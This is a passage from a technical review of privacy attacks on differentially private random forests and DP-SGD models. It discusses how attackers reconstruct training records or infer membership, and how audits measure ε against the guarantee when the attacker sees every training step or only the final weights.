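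They attribute this to differential privacy, arguing that no auxiliary information can undo the noise. That doesn't follow from the guarantee, which limits only what the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. Auxiliary information did help in the attack on noisy three-way counts, which did better when more columns were public.

Gorgé and colleagues point out that the scoring explains part of the result. Suppose a table has only two patients, Anna, who has diabetes, and Ben, who doesn't. An attacker who knows nothing else and guesses "one yes, one no" gets a perfect score, because the evaluator pairs each guess with the patient it fits. If the attacker also knows that Anna is a smoker over 65 and Ben is a non-smoker under 65, each guess is tied to a particular person, and an attacker who assigns the diabetes to Ben gets both answers wrong. The task therefore gets harder as the attacker learns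 more, so the extra knowledge may have helped even if the error stays the same. A fair comparison would be with random guessing on the same missing columns, since those guesses also lose the benefit of the pairing.

The noise probably explains the rest. To work out which of two similar patients has diabetes, the attacker needs a leaf that separates them, and such leaves hold very few people. In an ordinary forest, the attacker can get the answer from a count of 1 in that leaf, but can learn almost nothing from that count when the added noise averages 2 patients.

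The attack also can't use general knowledge about people to favor plausible combinations, such as smoking with lung disease. Gorgé and colleagues note that an attacker could add prior knowledge to the objective. For example, the solver could add the logarithm of each row's probability in the population to the score for the noise. They didn't test this, so their results may understate what a well-informed attacker could do with a few known columns.

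### Knowing the noise

The attack on private forests assumes that the attacker knows ε and the type of noise. Gorgé and colleagues justify this by noting that developers usually disclose ε and that disclosing it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The assumption may not matter much. By the formula that the attack uses for Laplace noise, the score for a count that needs noise of $l$ is

$$\log p_l = \log(1-e^{-\varepsilon_v}) - \varepsilon_v |l| - (\log 2)\cdot[l \neq 0],$$

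where the last bracket is 1 if the count needs any noise and 0 if it doesn't. The $\log(1-e^{-\varepsilon_v})$ term is the same for every table, so it doesn't affect the choice. The other terms penalise the total amount of noise and the number of counts that need any. Knowing ε only tells the attacker how to weigh one against the other. At $\varepsilon_v = 0.5$, fitting one more count exactly is worth as much as removing 1.4 patients' worth of noise elsewhere, and an attacker who wrongly assumed $\varepsilon_v = 1$ would value it at 0.7. The two searches would probably end at similar tables.

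An attacker could also estimate the amount of noise from the forest, because all ten trees sort the same patients. Without noise, the trees' totals would be identical, so the spread between them shows how much noise there is. With ten trees, this estimate would typically be off by about a quarter.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer chose the questions in the trees. The attack would still run if the developer had chosen them based on the data, but it wouldn't use any information the questions contain about the patients.

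### Counts, labels and separate trees

The attack depends heavily on what the forest stores in each leaf. If the clinic publishes only a majority label, such as "returned", the attacker learns that most patients in that leaf probably came back. They can't tell whether the leaf held three people, thirty or none, and they have no totals from which to estimate the size of the table. Ten depth-5 trees with two classes have 320 labels, so they reveal at most 320 bits about a table of 1,500 patients, whatever the value of ε. However, the forest then has to decide by a simple vote of its trees instead of averaging their probabilities, which may make it less accurate.

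If each tree trains on its own ten patients instead, the noise on each count averages only 0.2 patients at ε = 5. Most occupied leaves hold one person, so a tree nearly lists its ten patients, each with the outcome and the five answers on the path to their leaf. The forest contains none of their other answers. It may reveal up to 5.8 bits about each patient, compared with 1.5 bits when all ten trees share the data and the budget. Whole rows are still hard to recover, but an attacker would be much more certain about a third of each row.

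An attacker who can only query the forest sees less than one who has its parameters. A typical forest returns an average of the proportions in its leaves, so a leaf with one returning patient out of two contributes the same value as one with ten out of twenty. Everything an attacker can learn from queries also follows from the parameters, so query access can't expose the patients more. Gorgé and colleagues tested only attackers with the full forest, so the size of the difference is unknown.

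### Every training step or only the final model

For DP-SGD, the main difference in access is whether the attacker sees every step of training or only the finished weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* explains that the standard proof covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model, mainly because there are few ways to prove a stronger guarantee for the final model alone. Developers don't usually release the intermediate models, but if they do, an attacker can subtract each model from the one before it and divide by the learning rate to get the noisy gradient.

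In audits with planted records, the measured leakage can depend heavily on whether the attacker sees the training steps or only the final weights. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports that an audit with access to the training steps reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) found much less leakage in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, where the attacker sees only the final weights.

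| Model | Batch size | Guaranteed ε | Estimate for the final model | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 language model | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 language model | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

If the true ε were 1.7, a membership guess that starts at 50% could be right at most 85% of the time, compared with 99.97% at ε = 8. But an audit gives only a lower bound on the leak, so a better attack could raise both the 1.7 and the 85%.

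The estimates in the fourth column come from a simplified case with a linear loss, where a record's gradient is the same at every step. The final weights then depend only on the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. Suppose Anna's record is used in just one of 100 steps, with a gradient of length $C$ and noise of $0.25C$ per step. An attacker who sees that step finds a shift of four standard deviations. In the final model, the noise from all 100 steps adds up to $2.5C$, so the same shift is only 0.4 standard deviations. If her record is used in every step, the shift adds up to $100C$, or 40 standard deviations, and the final model gives an attacker as much evidence as seeing all 100 steps would.

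Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, confirmed this on real neural networks. Their attacker chooses a gradient in advance, puts its whole length into a single weight, then checks how far that weight moved. When they added this gradient at all 250 training steps, the measured ε matched the guarantee even though the attacker saw only the final model, so hiding the intermediate steps gave no extra privacy. When they added it at every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the measured ε fell below the guarantee.

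They then let the attacker also design how all the other gradients respond to the planted one, so that planting a single gradient early affects all later training. With large batches relative to the noise, the final model again revealed as much as the guarantee allows. With small batches it revealed less, but the leak leveled off above zero however long training went on. These results suggest that hiding the training steps benefits records that are used rarely, in training with small batches and a lot of noise.

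Real records are weaker than planted gradients, because their influence changes during training and an attacker can't choose it directly. Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, designed images to be as detectable as possible and measured an ε of 4.9 on MNIST, where the guaranteed ε was 10. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, tried three other kinds of planted image at the same guaranteed ε and measured 2.5 to 3.5 on MNIST and 0.5 to 2.9 on CIFAR-10.

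Modi and colleagues also show how much such measurements depend on the test. They added a filter to DP-SGD that drops the records with the largest gradients from each class, up to 10% of the data over the whole run. The guaranteed ε stayed the same, but the measured value fell to 0.7 or below for all three kinds of image. The filter seems to discard the planted images before the model learns them, so a low measured value is little evidence about the ordinary records that remain.

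A smaller privacy bound for the final model would need a proof, and the existing proofs cover limited cases. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove that the privacy loss stops growing with the number of steps if the developer hides the steps and keeps the weights within a bounded region. Their result requires gradients that don't jump, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks. No such result can hold for every dataset and model, because Steinke and colleagues built an artificial case in which the other training records make the network store a trace of each step in its weights, so the final model leaks as much as all the steps together.

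These audits test membership, and the evidence on reconstruction is less clear. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the gradient attack far outperformed the reconstructor at large ε. But the two attacks differ in method and side knowledge as well as in access, so access may not explain the whole gap. A better attack on the final weights might narrow it, particularly when the missing record takes part in every step.
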